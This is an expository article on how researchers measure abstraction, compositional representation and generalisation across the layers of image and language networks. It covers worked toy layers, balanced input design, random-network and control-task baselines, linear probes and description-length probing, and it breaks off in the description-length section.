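# Measuring abstraction and compositionality in the layers of deep networks, and what the measures say about generalisation

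## What abstraction, compositionality and generalisation mean for a network's layers

A deep neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. In symbols, a layer with weights W that receives the list x computes h = g(Wx), where g is the non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the network's final outputs closer to the correct answers for a set of examples. Without the non-linear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of linear steps amounts to a single linear step (Bengio,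 Courville and Vincent, 2012, *Representation Learning*).

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies an eight-layer image network. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in total. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the photograph, then keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling. The fifth layer outputs 9,216 activations, and the last layer gives a probability for each of 1,000 kinds of object.

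A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations the layer produces for it, whether or not that vector stands for anything. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates this functional use of the word, which AI research shares with neuroscience, from the use common in philosophy of science, where a representation corresponds to some aspect of the world. A concept is a property of the input, such as shape or colour, that takes one of several values. The claim at issue is that successive layers encode increasingly abstract concepts and compose them from the simpler ones in the layers below.

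### Where the claim came from

*Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (Bengio, 2009) gives an early and full statement of the idea. It describes a hierarchy running from edges to local shapes, then to parts of objects, and finally to a category such as "man". Very many images fit that label, and two of them may differ at almost every pixel, so no simple rule on pixels can pick them out. Bengio considered a concept more abstract when its connection to raw perception is more remote and passes through other concepts. The primate visual system, which detects edges and then increasingly complex shapes, partly inspired the hierarchy. Bengio presented the hierarchy as a goal for what the layers should hold, and conceded that designers do not know in advance the right representation for each level.

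Three years later Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to hope for such a hierarchy. The first is that depth lets a network re-use features, since the number of paths from input to output can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The second is that abstract concepts can often be built out of less abstract ones, though they said only that deep networks "can potentially" arrive at more abstract features.

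The popular form of this idea came from pictures of what each layer responds to. To see which pattern in a photograph had caused a given activation, Zeiler and Fergus fed photographs through a trained network, set all the other activations in that layer to zero, and ran the operations backwards down to the pixels. Pooling loses the position of the strongest response, so they recorded those positions on the way up and used them on the way down. For each filter, they displayed the patterns behind its nine strongest activations. Layer 2 responded to corners and to conjunctions of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh and to text, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses. They also shifted, rotated and rescaled five photographs. Small changes altered the first layer's activations drastically and the seventh layer's much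 less, although rotation still disturbed the output for most objects. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still describes the hierarchy as running from edges to simple structures of edges, then to noses or eyes, and then to a face.

Pictures are weak evidence for such a general claim. According to the review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), the main problem is that the interpretation is subjective and usually rests on visual inspection by the people who devised the method. Zeiler and Fergus chose their filters at random, which guards against showing only the most appealing ones, but someone still had to look at nine patches and decide that "dog face" was the right description. That judgement can easily go wrong. The nine patches for one filter in layer 5 seem to have little in common, but the reconstruction shows that the filter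 responds to the grass in the background. Features also do not always appear in the textbook order. In the network of *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), the familiar edge-like filters appear only in the third layer.

Duede's objection is more basic. Each layer's output feeds the next, so a network composes functions, but it does not follow that it composes concepts. Duede's example, from materials science, is a network trained to predict the formation enthalpy of compounds, roughly the heat absorbed or released when they form. The researchers saw that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table and that later layers were more related to interactions between elements, and they concluded that the network had learned chemistry layer by layer. Duede thinks they assumed the point at issue, that the layers hold such contents at all. The objection is hard to answer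 by appealing to architecture, because an untrained network with random weights composes functions just as much as a trained one does. But a claim such as "this layer encodes shape" can still be tested if it is given a numerical meaning, because a measurement could then show that it is false.

### Three meanings of abstraction

A layer is abstract if it encodes a concept in a way that does not depend on the other details of the input. Researchers define this precisely in quite different ways, so a layer can be abstract under one definition but not another.

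In the most familiar sense, an abstract layer discards irrelevant detail. If only shape matters, a red square and a blue square should produce nearly the same activations. Bengio and colleagues call features that ignore such differences invariant. Image networks have some invariance by design, because pooling keeps the strength of a response and drops its exact position. But designers can seldom tell in advance which details a later task will need, so Bengio and colleagues preferred to disentangle the factors behind the data, separating as many as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. A conference abstract in the proceedings of the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), with Marcus Benna as corresponding author, states that neurons that discard all information about specific examples can represent only one abstract variable.

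Abstraction can also mean that a layer encodes a concept the same way in every context. For example, shape is abstract in this sense if changing a circle to a square moves the activations in the same direction for red objects as for blue ones, even if colour remains fully readable. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses the word this way. It gives the classic example of word vectors, where the step from "queen" to "king" should run roughly parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". Several concepts can be abstract in this sense at once. Benna's abstract reports this in three brain areas of monkeys performing a reversal-learning task, and a similar arrangement in a simulated multi-layer network.

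*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* gives evidence that neurons can carry information without encoding it consistently. A classifier's accuracy at reading shape from the neurons did not change significantly as the animals learned. However, classifiers trained on one set of stimuli became better at reading shape in another, and the correlation between the neurons' shape preferences across sets rose from 0.15 to 0.48. Learning therefore changed the format of information that was already present. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applies similar measures to language models.

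Other work equates abstraction with compression. In *Abstraction Mechanisms Predict Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Gain and Siegelmann (2019) start from a neuroscience definition of abstraction as the forming of general representations that compress information and retain only what is relevant. They replace the abstractness of an input with its Shannon entropy, which for an image measures how varied the pixel values are. A handwritten 8, for example, has higher entropy than a handwritten 1. They ask whether images with higher entropy produce relatively more activity in the deeper layers. Replacing abstractness with entropy is a large substitution, because a screen of random static has very high entropy and depicts nothing. Gain and Siegelmann leave it to future psychological experiments to check whether compressibility and abstractness are the same.

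Unlike discarding irrelevant detail, compression can be defined without reference to a concept. A layer that kept the background and lost the object might need very few numbers, but it would be useless for recognising shape. Because the measures rest on such different definitions, they can disagree about the same layer.

### Compositional representation and compositional behaviour

Bengio used composition to describe a relation between layers, in which a later layer builds its features out of those in an earlier one. Most measures of compositionality instead concern wholes and parts within a single layer. A layer has a compositional representation when a fixed rule can compute its representation of a whole from representations of the parts. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) makes this definition exact. The researcher chooses a rule for combining two vectors,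 such as addition, and finds one vector for each elementary part, such as "red" and "square". The layer is compositional to the extent that the combined vector for "red square" is close to the vector the layer produces for a red square. The rule must be restricted in some way, because an unrestricted rule could store the layer's vector for every whole.

*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the same definition to language. It treats a phrase as the whole, splits it into two parts according to its grammatical structure, and searches for the function that best predicts the phrase's vector from the vectors of those parts.

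A network shows compositional behaviour, or compositional generalisation, when it responds correctly to new combinations of parts that it saw in training. For example, a network trained on red squares, red circles and blue circles should also give the right answer for a blue square. This can be tested from the network's outputs alone. Neither compositional behaviour nor compositional representation guarantees the other. One layer may represent the blue square as the sum of a "blue" vector and a "square" vector, but the layers above it may still respond wrongly to a sum that never occurred in training. A network can also give the right answer when its hidden vectors are not such sums, provided that the deviations don't affect the output.

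### Three kinds of generalisation

"Generalisation" without a qualifier usually means performance on ordinary test data, which are new examples from the same source as the training data. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on this new data. Gain and Siegelmann define it using error rates, which is equivalent. A network with a small gap is not necessarily good. A network that scores 60 per cent on both sets has no gap, but it is far less useful than one that scores 100 per cent on the training data and 90 per cent on new data, a gap of ten points.

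Success on new combinations is a stricter requirement than success on ordinary test data. Ordinary test data contain the same combinations as the training data, in about the same proportions, so a network could succeed on them by memorising what to do for each combination separately. Such memorisation doesn't help with combinations that the experimenter has withheld from training.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training data and the test data, as when a network trained on photographs has to label drawings. Bengio and colleagues describe a related setting, domain adaptation, in which the inputs change but the quantity to predict stays the same. Testing on a withheld combination also involves a shift, but every part is familiar, whereas under other shifts the parts themselves may look new.

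A single network can achieve one of these outcomes without the others. Duede mentions image classifiers that pick up on the blurry backgrounds common in wildlife photography. Such a classifier can do well on ordinary test photographs, which have the same blur, and fail on an eagle in front of a sharp background. Yang and colleagues note that many neuroscientists think abstraction, in the sense of consistent encoding, supports both compositional generalisation and generalisation to shifted data. This still needs testing, and the layer that scores as the most abstract may not be the one that transfers best.

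### Two small layers as a worked example

The measures are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work out by hand. Following Yang and colleagues, let shape s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let colour c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose two imaginary layers have three activations each. The mean representation is the average over many images with the same shape and colour. It is (s, c, sc) in Layer A and (2s, c, sc) in Layer B. Individual images scatter around these averages because they also differ in other ways, such as size and position. In both layers this scatter is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

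| Input | s | c | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Blue square | +1 | −1 | (1, −1, −1) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Red circle | −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, −1) | (−2, 1, −1) |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 1) | (−2, −1, 1) |

In Layer A every point is the same distance from the other three, so neither shape nor colour stands out. Layer B has the same arrangement, stretched only along the shape axis, as training on a shape task might do.

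The third coordinate, sc, is the interaction component, the part of a representation that depends on a combination of concept values and cannot be written as a sum of one term per concept. If sc were a number for the shape plus a number for the colour, its values for the red square and the blue circle would have the same total as its values for the blue square and the red circle, since each pair contains one square, one circle, one red object and one blue object. The totals are in fact 2 and −2, so sc cannot be such a sum.

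The form of the example is general, because any function of two such variables has a unique expansion m + s·u + c·v + sc·w, where m, u, v and w are fixed vectors. Yang and colleagues build their theory on this expansion. The mean representations of a real layer therefore have this form for any two concepts with two values each, and only the lengths and directions of the vectors vary from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues call sc the "noise" direction because it makes the encoding of shape vary with colour, but it is systematic and unrelated to the random scatter of individual images.

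The interaction component also affects generalisation to new combinations. Suppose that an output unit computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and is trained to output s on the averages for every combination except the blue square. If the layer supplied only s and c, exactly one solution would fit the three familiar combinations, and it would give the correct +1 for the blue square. With the third coordinate there are many solutions. For any number k, the output s + k(1 + s − c − sc) is correct on the three familiar combinations, because the bracket is zero for each of them. The bracket equals 4 for the blue square, so the output there is 1 + 4k. With k = 0 the unit generalises, but with k = −1/2 it labels the blue square a circle. All these solutions fit the training examples exactly, so which one the network learns depends on the training procedure.

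## Choosing the inputs, the layers and the baselines

The averages for layers A and B were given. For a real network, a researcher has to choose the inputs, decide where to read the activations, and find out what an untrained network would score. A careless choice at any of these steps can produce a high score for a layer that doesn't encode the concept.

### Crossing the concepts

A crossed input set contains every combination of concept values. Two shapes and two colours give four combinations, and k concepts with n values each give n^k. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) call this grid of combinations the concept space in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. One of the image sets they use, dSprites, varies six concepts: shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour.

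Each combination of shape and colour should have the same number of images. Suppose instead that there are as many squares as circles, but 90 per cent of the squares are red and 90 per cent of the circles are blue. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's frozen representations. Even if a layer encodes colour and nothing about shape, a probe for shape can be right 90 per cent of the time by classifying every red object as a square and every blue object as a circle. On a balanced set, the same rule is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

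Imbalance also distorts estimates of directions. Researchers often estimate the shape direction by subtracting the average representation of the circles from that of the squares. In Layer A, a balanced set gives the correct direction, (2, 0, 0). The unbalanced set gives (2, 1.6, 0), because colour averages +0.8 among the squares and −0.8 among the circles. This estimate mixes colour into shape and is 39 degrees off.

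If the data are unbalanced but include every combination, the researcher can average within each combination and then weight the combinations equally. This fails when a combination is missing, such as Uselis and colleagues' example of a pink cat on the moon, so researchers often use computer-generated images. In text, researchers can easily overlook concepts that need crossing. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 language models and found that accuracy depended strongly on word frequency. If the plural nouns in a test set are also the rarer ones, a researcher can mistake frequency for number, just as colour was mistaken for shape.

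### Holding out combinations

To test whether a probe has learned shape independently of colour, the researcher has to hold out a whole combination, such as all the blue squares. Holding out a random fifth of the images leaves every combination in the training set, so the probe can still succeed by memorising each combination. Since one combination may be unusually easy or hard, it is better to repeat the test with each held out in turn.

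Larger grids allow more ways to choose the training and test combinations. Uselis and colleagues list earlier designs, including one that trains on a random 70 per cent of the combinations and another that only requires every concept value to appear at least once. Their own main experiment is harder, with probes trained on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested on a different 10 per cent.

They also work out when a training set contains a clean comparison for every concept, meaning two combinations that differ only in that concept. Six two-valued concepts give 64 combinations. A planned set needs only seven: one starting combination and six others that each change a different concept. A random set needs 33 to guarantee a clean comparison for every concept, because the 64 combinations form 32 pairs that differ only in shape, and a set of 32 could contain just one combination from each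 pair. The same count applies to the other five concepts.

A held-out combination can be new to the probe without being new to the network. Uselis and colleagues test networks such as CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions from the web, and its training data may well have included the combinations held out from the probe. Success on these combinations shows that the representation lets a simple probe generalise. To show that the network itself generalises to new combinations, researchers have to remove those combinations from its training data, which usually means training it from scratch.

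### Where to read the activations

In a layer that computes h = g(Wx), one can measure either the weighted sums Wx, before the non-linear function, or the activations h after it. The two can differ a great deal. For example, a weighted sum equal to s + c has no interaction component. Replacing its negative values with zero leaves 2 for the red square and 0 for the other three shape-colour combinations, which expands to 0.5 + 0.5s + 0.5c + 0.5sc. The interaction is now as large as the shape term. This step can also change the abstraction score, which measures whether a concept keeps its direction across contexts.

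Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add further choices. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. Every layer adds an update to each vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and part from a small network that processes each token separately.

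Li and Subramani compared probes on the attention outputs with probes on the residual stream. When the probes predicted a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", their accuracy in the middle layers was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the stream. Probing the stream is usually the better way to find out what information is available, but it is a poor way to find out which layer produced that information, because whatever the second layer adds may still be there at the twentieth. To credit a layer with a concept, researchers have to compare the stream before and after that layer.

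The reading position also matters. In models that predict the next token, information flows only forwards through the text, so only the last token's vector can reflect all of it. For a word split into several pieces, Li and Subramani read the last piece. Averaging over all the tokens is also common, but the first token can dominate the average. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that, in models that place a fixed marker at the start of the text, the length of the marker's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers.

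Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the marker's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1. The marker contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, and the other 99 tokens together contribute at most 0.99. Because the marker comes first and receives no information from later tokens, its vector is the same for every text. Any two texts of this length will therefore have averages with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, whatever they are about. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the lengths even out again in the last layers, so the effect changes with depth and could by itself make a plot of similarity against depth rise and fall. Leaving the first token out of the average removes most of the problem.

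### Centring, scaling and whitening

Centring subtracts the average representation from every vector. Scaling, or standardising, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Whitening finds uncorrelated directions of variation in the representations and rescales them to equal variance. It replaces each vector x with Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how every pair of coordinates varies together.

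These steps matter because most measures use cosines or distances. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ over all coordinates, divided by the product of the two lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In Layer A, any two combinations have a cosine of −1/3. If we add a fourth coordinate that equals 10 for every input, the cosine becomes 99/103, or about 0.96, and all four combinations look almost identical, although their shapes and colours are as distinct as before. Centring removes the constant and restores the cosine to −1/3.

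Centring doesn't help if the extra coordinate varies. For example, it might be +10 for bright images and −10 for dark ones, with brightness unrelated to shape and colour. A bright and a dark red square then have a cosine of −0.94 and a squared distance of 400, whereas a bright red square and a bright blue circle have a cosine of 0.96 and a squared distance of 8. By either measure, the layer seems to encode little besides brightness. Scaling brings the squared distances to 4 and 8, so shape and colour again have a clear effect.

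Language models do have such coordinates. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into the contributions of single coordinates for four models, each with 768 coordinates per token. In two layers of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate supplied about 99 per cent or more of the average cosine between random tokens. In XLNet's last layer, that kind of coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. After one coordinate was removed from that layer, the cosines explained only 2.8 per cent of the variance in the original ones. The dominant coordinates tracked a token's position and punctuation, and setting them to zero did not change the models' predictions in proportion to their share of the cosine. Scaling made the cosines agree better with human judgements of word similarity.

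The problem persists in newer models. In 20 of 24 recent models, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found tokens with an activation that was both above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same vector. The largest value, in Gemma3-27B-it, was close to 700,000, in a vector whose median was about 31. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports similar activations in image networks, including transformers and a convolutional network where they grow gradually with depth.

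Whether a researcher sees these very large activations can depend on which token positions they read. Li and Subramani recorded activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found an enormous vector in Llama-3-8B at the opening marker. Li and Subramani read activations only at words, which probably explains the difference. A direction that distorts a measurement may still be useful to the network. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the update that creates the enormous vector, the usual attention from later tokens to the marker disappeared.

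Scaling treats coordinates one at a time, so it can miss a dominant direction spread across many of them, which whitening catches. Uselis and colleagues illustrate this with additive R², the share of the variance that a sum of one vector per concept value explains. In one constructed example, the representation contained no information about the second of two concepts, yet additive R² was 0.991 because the first concept supplied nearly all the variance. Whitening reduced it to 0.564. The score stayed that high because the example has only two dimensions, each of which holds half the variance after whitening. The first concept therefore still accounts for about 0.5, and the rest comes from noise that the sum fits by chance.

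However, whitening the four averages turns Layer B into Layer A exactly, which erases an emphasis on shape that training may have produced. Whitening individual images instead, with their random scatter, reduces shape from twice as strong as colour to 1.26 times as strong. Whitening also magnifies directions that contain little except noise, and estimating Σ properly requires more images than coordinates. It is sensible to report scores with and without whitening, and to compute μ and Σ from the training combinations only, so that the held-out ones don't influence the result.

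### Baselines

The layers of an untrained network still preserve much of the input, so a concept that is easy to decode from the input may also be easy to decode from those layers. The random-network baseline therefore repeats the whole measurement on a network with the same architecture but random weights. This also addresses part of Duede's objection, because the score a random network reaches cannot be evidence of learned concepts.

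*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, an early language model, after giving it random weights. They passed 300 film reviews through it and averaged its activations over the tokens. Several directions in its layers correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

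The correlations were partly a matter of running many tests. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, 600 tests on pure noise yield about 30 "findings", and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove them. The probe's success needs a different remedy. Méloux and colleagues repeat the measurement on B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

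A small p means that random networks seldom do as well. With B = 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 0.048, so a 5 per cent threshold requires at least about 20.

They applied the test with B = 100. For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers came closer. At a 5 per cent threshold, this means at least five of the hundred random networks matched or beat each trained layer. This is probably because an average over tokens still reveals which words a review contains, even after random layers, and words such as "awful" are enough to identify its sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

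The third test probed Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of named places. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained vectors for the input tokens and randomised only the layers above them. A linear probe explained about 45 per cent of the variance from the input vectors alone and about 38 per cent after the last random layer. It explained more from the trained layers, and clearly more towards the last of them. The trained layers therefore add some information about geography, but much of what a probe finds was already in the input vectors. If the researchers had randomised those vectors too, the baseline would have been lower, and all of this information would have seemed to come from the trained layers.

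Other methods fail in the same way. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Heap and colleagues found directions that appeared interpretable in transformers with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

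An untrained baseline can also show which part of a result comes from training. In the image networks that Uselis and colleagues studied, the directions for a single concept were more alike than directions for different concepts. An untrained network showed the same pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that training produced it. But the overlap between concepts averaged 0.32 in the untrained network and about 0.1 in the trained ones.

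Shuffling the concept labels is a narrower test that shows what score the method would reach with the same number of inputs and coordinates if the labels meant nothing. Li and Subramani gave each word a random label and trained the same probes on these labels. In the early layers, linear probes predicted a word's base form with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0, but they did almost as well on the random labels, which suggests that they had largely memorised words. For grammatical endings, accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 higher with the real labels than with the random ones.

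On a crossed set, shuffling labels image by image is too lenient, because it gives different labels to images of the same combination. Shuffling the labels of whole combinations is stricter, but it needs a grid larger than two by two. Four combinations split into two equal groups in only three ways: by shape, by colour, or by the interaction sc. In Layer A, all three splits are equally easy to read, so a high score for shape would not distinguish it from the other two.

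A researcher should repeat the measurement on several networks trained from different seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Testing one network on ten thousand images gives a precise score for that network, but doesn't show how much the score would change if the network were retrained. Developers of large models usually release only one training run, and researchers can then vary only the inputs. Chen and colleagues repeated the measurement for four of their models on five random samples of 1,000 texts each, and the standard deviation of the largest activation was at most about 10 per cent of its average. This suggests that the choice of texts made little difference, but the variation between training runs is still unknown.

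## Probes: what can be read from each layer

The simplest way to measure what a layer encodes is to train a probe on it and see how well the probe predicts the concept for new inputs. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did this at every layer of several image networks. They froze each network, recorded the vector h_k that layer k produced for each image, and trained a separate classifier for each layer. The classifier computes

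softmax(W h_k + b),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes only the probe's own weights, W and b, so it cannot affect the network. The training problem is also convex, which means that the search for the best weights cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The researcher then plots the probe's error on new images against k.

One of their networks, ResNet-50, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the probes predicted the same classes. The error fell at almost every step, from 99 per cent on the input to 94 per cent after the first of 16 blocks of layers, 77 per cent after the eighth and 31 per cent after the last. Part of this fall could come from layer size, because the probes had 256 inputs in the early blocks and 2,048 in the last ones. But the error also dropped from 77 to 51 per cent across six blocks where the probes all had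 1,024 inputs.

A linear probe's error can fall with depth even though no layer can hold more information about the class than the layer below it, because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use. The pixels of a photograph already determine whether it contains a lion, but no weighted sum of pixels separates lions from everything else.

The curve is weaker evidence of growing abstraction than it looks. The probes predicted the labels that the network was trained to output, and the network's last step is a linear classifier, so training separates these classes in the last layer. Probe accuracy for another concept, such as background colour, could just as well fall with depth. Random layers can also lower a probe's error. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 to 2 per cent across untrained layers.

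### The order of linguistic tasks in language models

Probes can also locate concepts that nobody trained the network to output. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used eight linguistic tasks to test whether BERT's layers follow the same fixed sequence as older language software, which started with parts of speech and grammatical structure and ended with meaning.

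Information about a word may be spread over several layers, so their probes combined layers instead of reading one at a time. In one measurement, the probe received a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights s_ℓ along with its own. The sum of ℓ·s_ℓ over all layers ℓ then gives the average depth that the probe relied on. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain Δ_ℓ in the score when layer ℓ became available. The "expected layer" is

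Σ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ,

summed over every layer above the input vectors. By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was much the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, at similar relative depths.

These averages can fall at layers where nothing happens. If 70 per cent of the gain on a task came at layer 1 and 30 per cent at layer 20, the expected layer would be 6.7. Named entities came close to this pattern, as many examples were resolved at layer 1 and a long tail of harder ones at later layers. The two measures also give different absolute depths. In the 24-layer model, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. The order can also reverse within a single sentence. For "he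 smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and relabelled it as an organisation only after its semantic role had become clear.

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They found that even information about parts of speech was spread over different parts of the network, and cautioned that the sequence may be less neat than it seems. Niu and colleagues (2022) challenged the sequence more directly, arguing that the evidence for a separation by layer was inconclusive.

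Work on current models still supports the broad idea that syntax is encoded in earlier layers than semantics. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls this order an emerging consensus, and its own geometric method partly confirms it. But the accuracy curves differ a lot from model to model. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) compares two models with about a billion weights each. In Llama-3.2-1B, probe accuracy rose steeply through the early and middle layers and then levelled off, whereas in Gemma-3-1B it was highest at the input and fell to chance by the final layer. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports a third shape, for probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that had to distinguish texts with linguistic features associated with women from texts with features associated with men. Their accuracy was at chance on the token vectors, 96 per cent after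 one layer, 98.8 per cent at layer 5 and nearly flat from there to layer 28.

Accuracies at chance are somewhat suspicious, because an average of token vectors usually reveals which words a text contains. One possible cause is the scale of the activations. Probes are often trained with a penalty on large weights, which makes it hard for them to use a concept whose activations are small, either because the whole vector is small or because a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Chen and colleagues recorded an enormous activation in a larger Gemma 3 model, so the same problem might contribute to the decline in Gemma-3-1B. Repeating the probes on standardised activations would show whether scale is the cause.

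In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), by contrast, probes for properties of whole languages, such as their family, gave very different scores for Llama and Gemma in the shallow layers but increasingly similar scores in deeper layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) used a multilingual collection of text tasks and found that the best layer was about 70 per cent of the way up in Qwen3 models and about halfway up in Llama3 and Gemma3 models. The best layer beat the last layer in every model. Results also depended on where inside a layer the probe was applied. A claim that a concept is "in the middle layers" therefore needs to specify the model, the reading point and the probe.

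### Readability in the two example layers

In Layer A, the average representations are (s, c, sc) and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A probe along the shape axis labels an image a square if its first coordinate is positive. The average for squares is one standard deviation from this boundary, so the noise puts about 16 per cent of squares on the wrong side. In Layer B, the average is two standard deviations away and the error is 2.3 per cent, so shape is easier to read from Layer B.

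If the researcher instead trains the probe to read sc, which separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, the error is 16 per cent in both layers, the same as for shape in Layer A. Even a better probe would have equal error on shape and sc in Layer A, because swapping any two of the layer's coordinates gives the same four points with the same noise. High accuracy shows that a layer separates two groups of inputs, but not that it encodes a concept in a way that carries over to other contexts. To test that, the researcher must try the probe in a context it was not trained on.

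A further problem is that a more powerful probe may compute the property itself. If a layer has only the coordinates (c, sc), no linear probe can classify the shapes of all four averages correctly, because the averages for squares lie at two diagonally opposite corners of the grid and those for circles at the other two. A probe with a hidden layer can classify them by learning to multiply c by sc, which gives s, so it is combining information that the layer holds only in separate coordinates. Researchers who favour simple probes want to exclude such cases, while others argue that a network may well encode useful properties non-linearly.

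### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the control task, the test with random word labels that Li and Subramani later used. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

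They tested this on ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers on top of a layer of word vectors. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags, and a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3. On the random tags they scored 71.2 and 92.8 per cent, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 points. The larger probe's extra capacity had gone almost entirely into memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

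Linear probes aren't always enough. When predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0 per cent accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3. But the larger probe scored 93.0 on the control task, so its selectivity was negative, and it is unclear how much of the 3.3-point gain reflects structure that the simpler probe could not read.

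Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear tagging probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses this.

Whether that should count against the first layer is debatable. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best possible model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike real tagging. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real tagging, but it always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads information out by prompting the language model. This method ranked worst of the probes tested on selectivity, although an earlier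 experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The control task assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, which is false if the representation makes words easy to recognise.

A control is most useful when it matches a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to vectors taken from the written reasoning of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict which vectors lead to success when inserted into another run of the model. Vectors from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors from the same position. Probes are scored by the chance that they rank a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA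 and 0.26 for Qwen, a margin that position alone cannot explain.

### Description length

Another remedy is to measure how much a probe has to learn before it becomes accurate. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a communication problem. A sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits for that label. This is 1 bit when the probe treats two labels as equally likely, 0.15 bits when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 3.3 bits when it gives the correct label a probability of 0.1.

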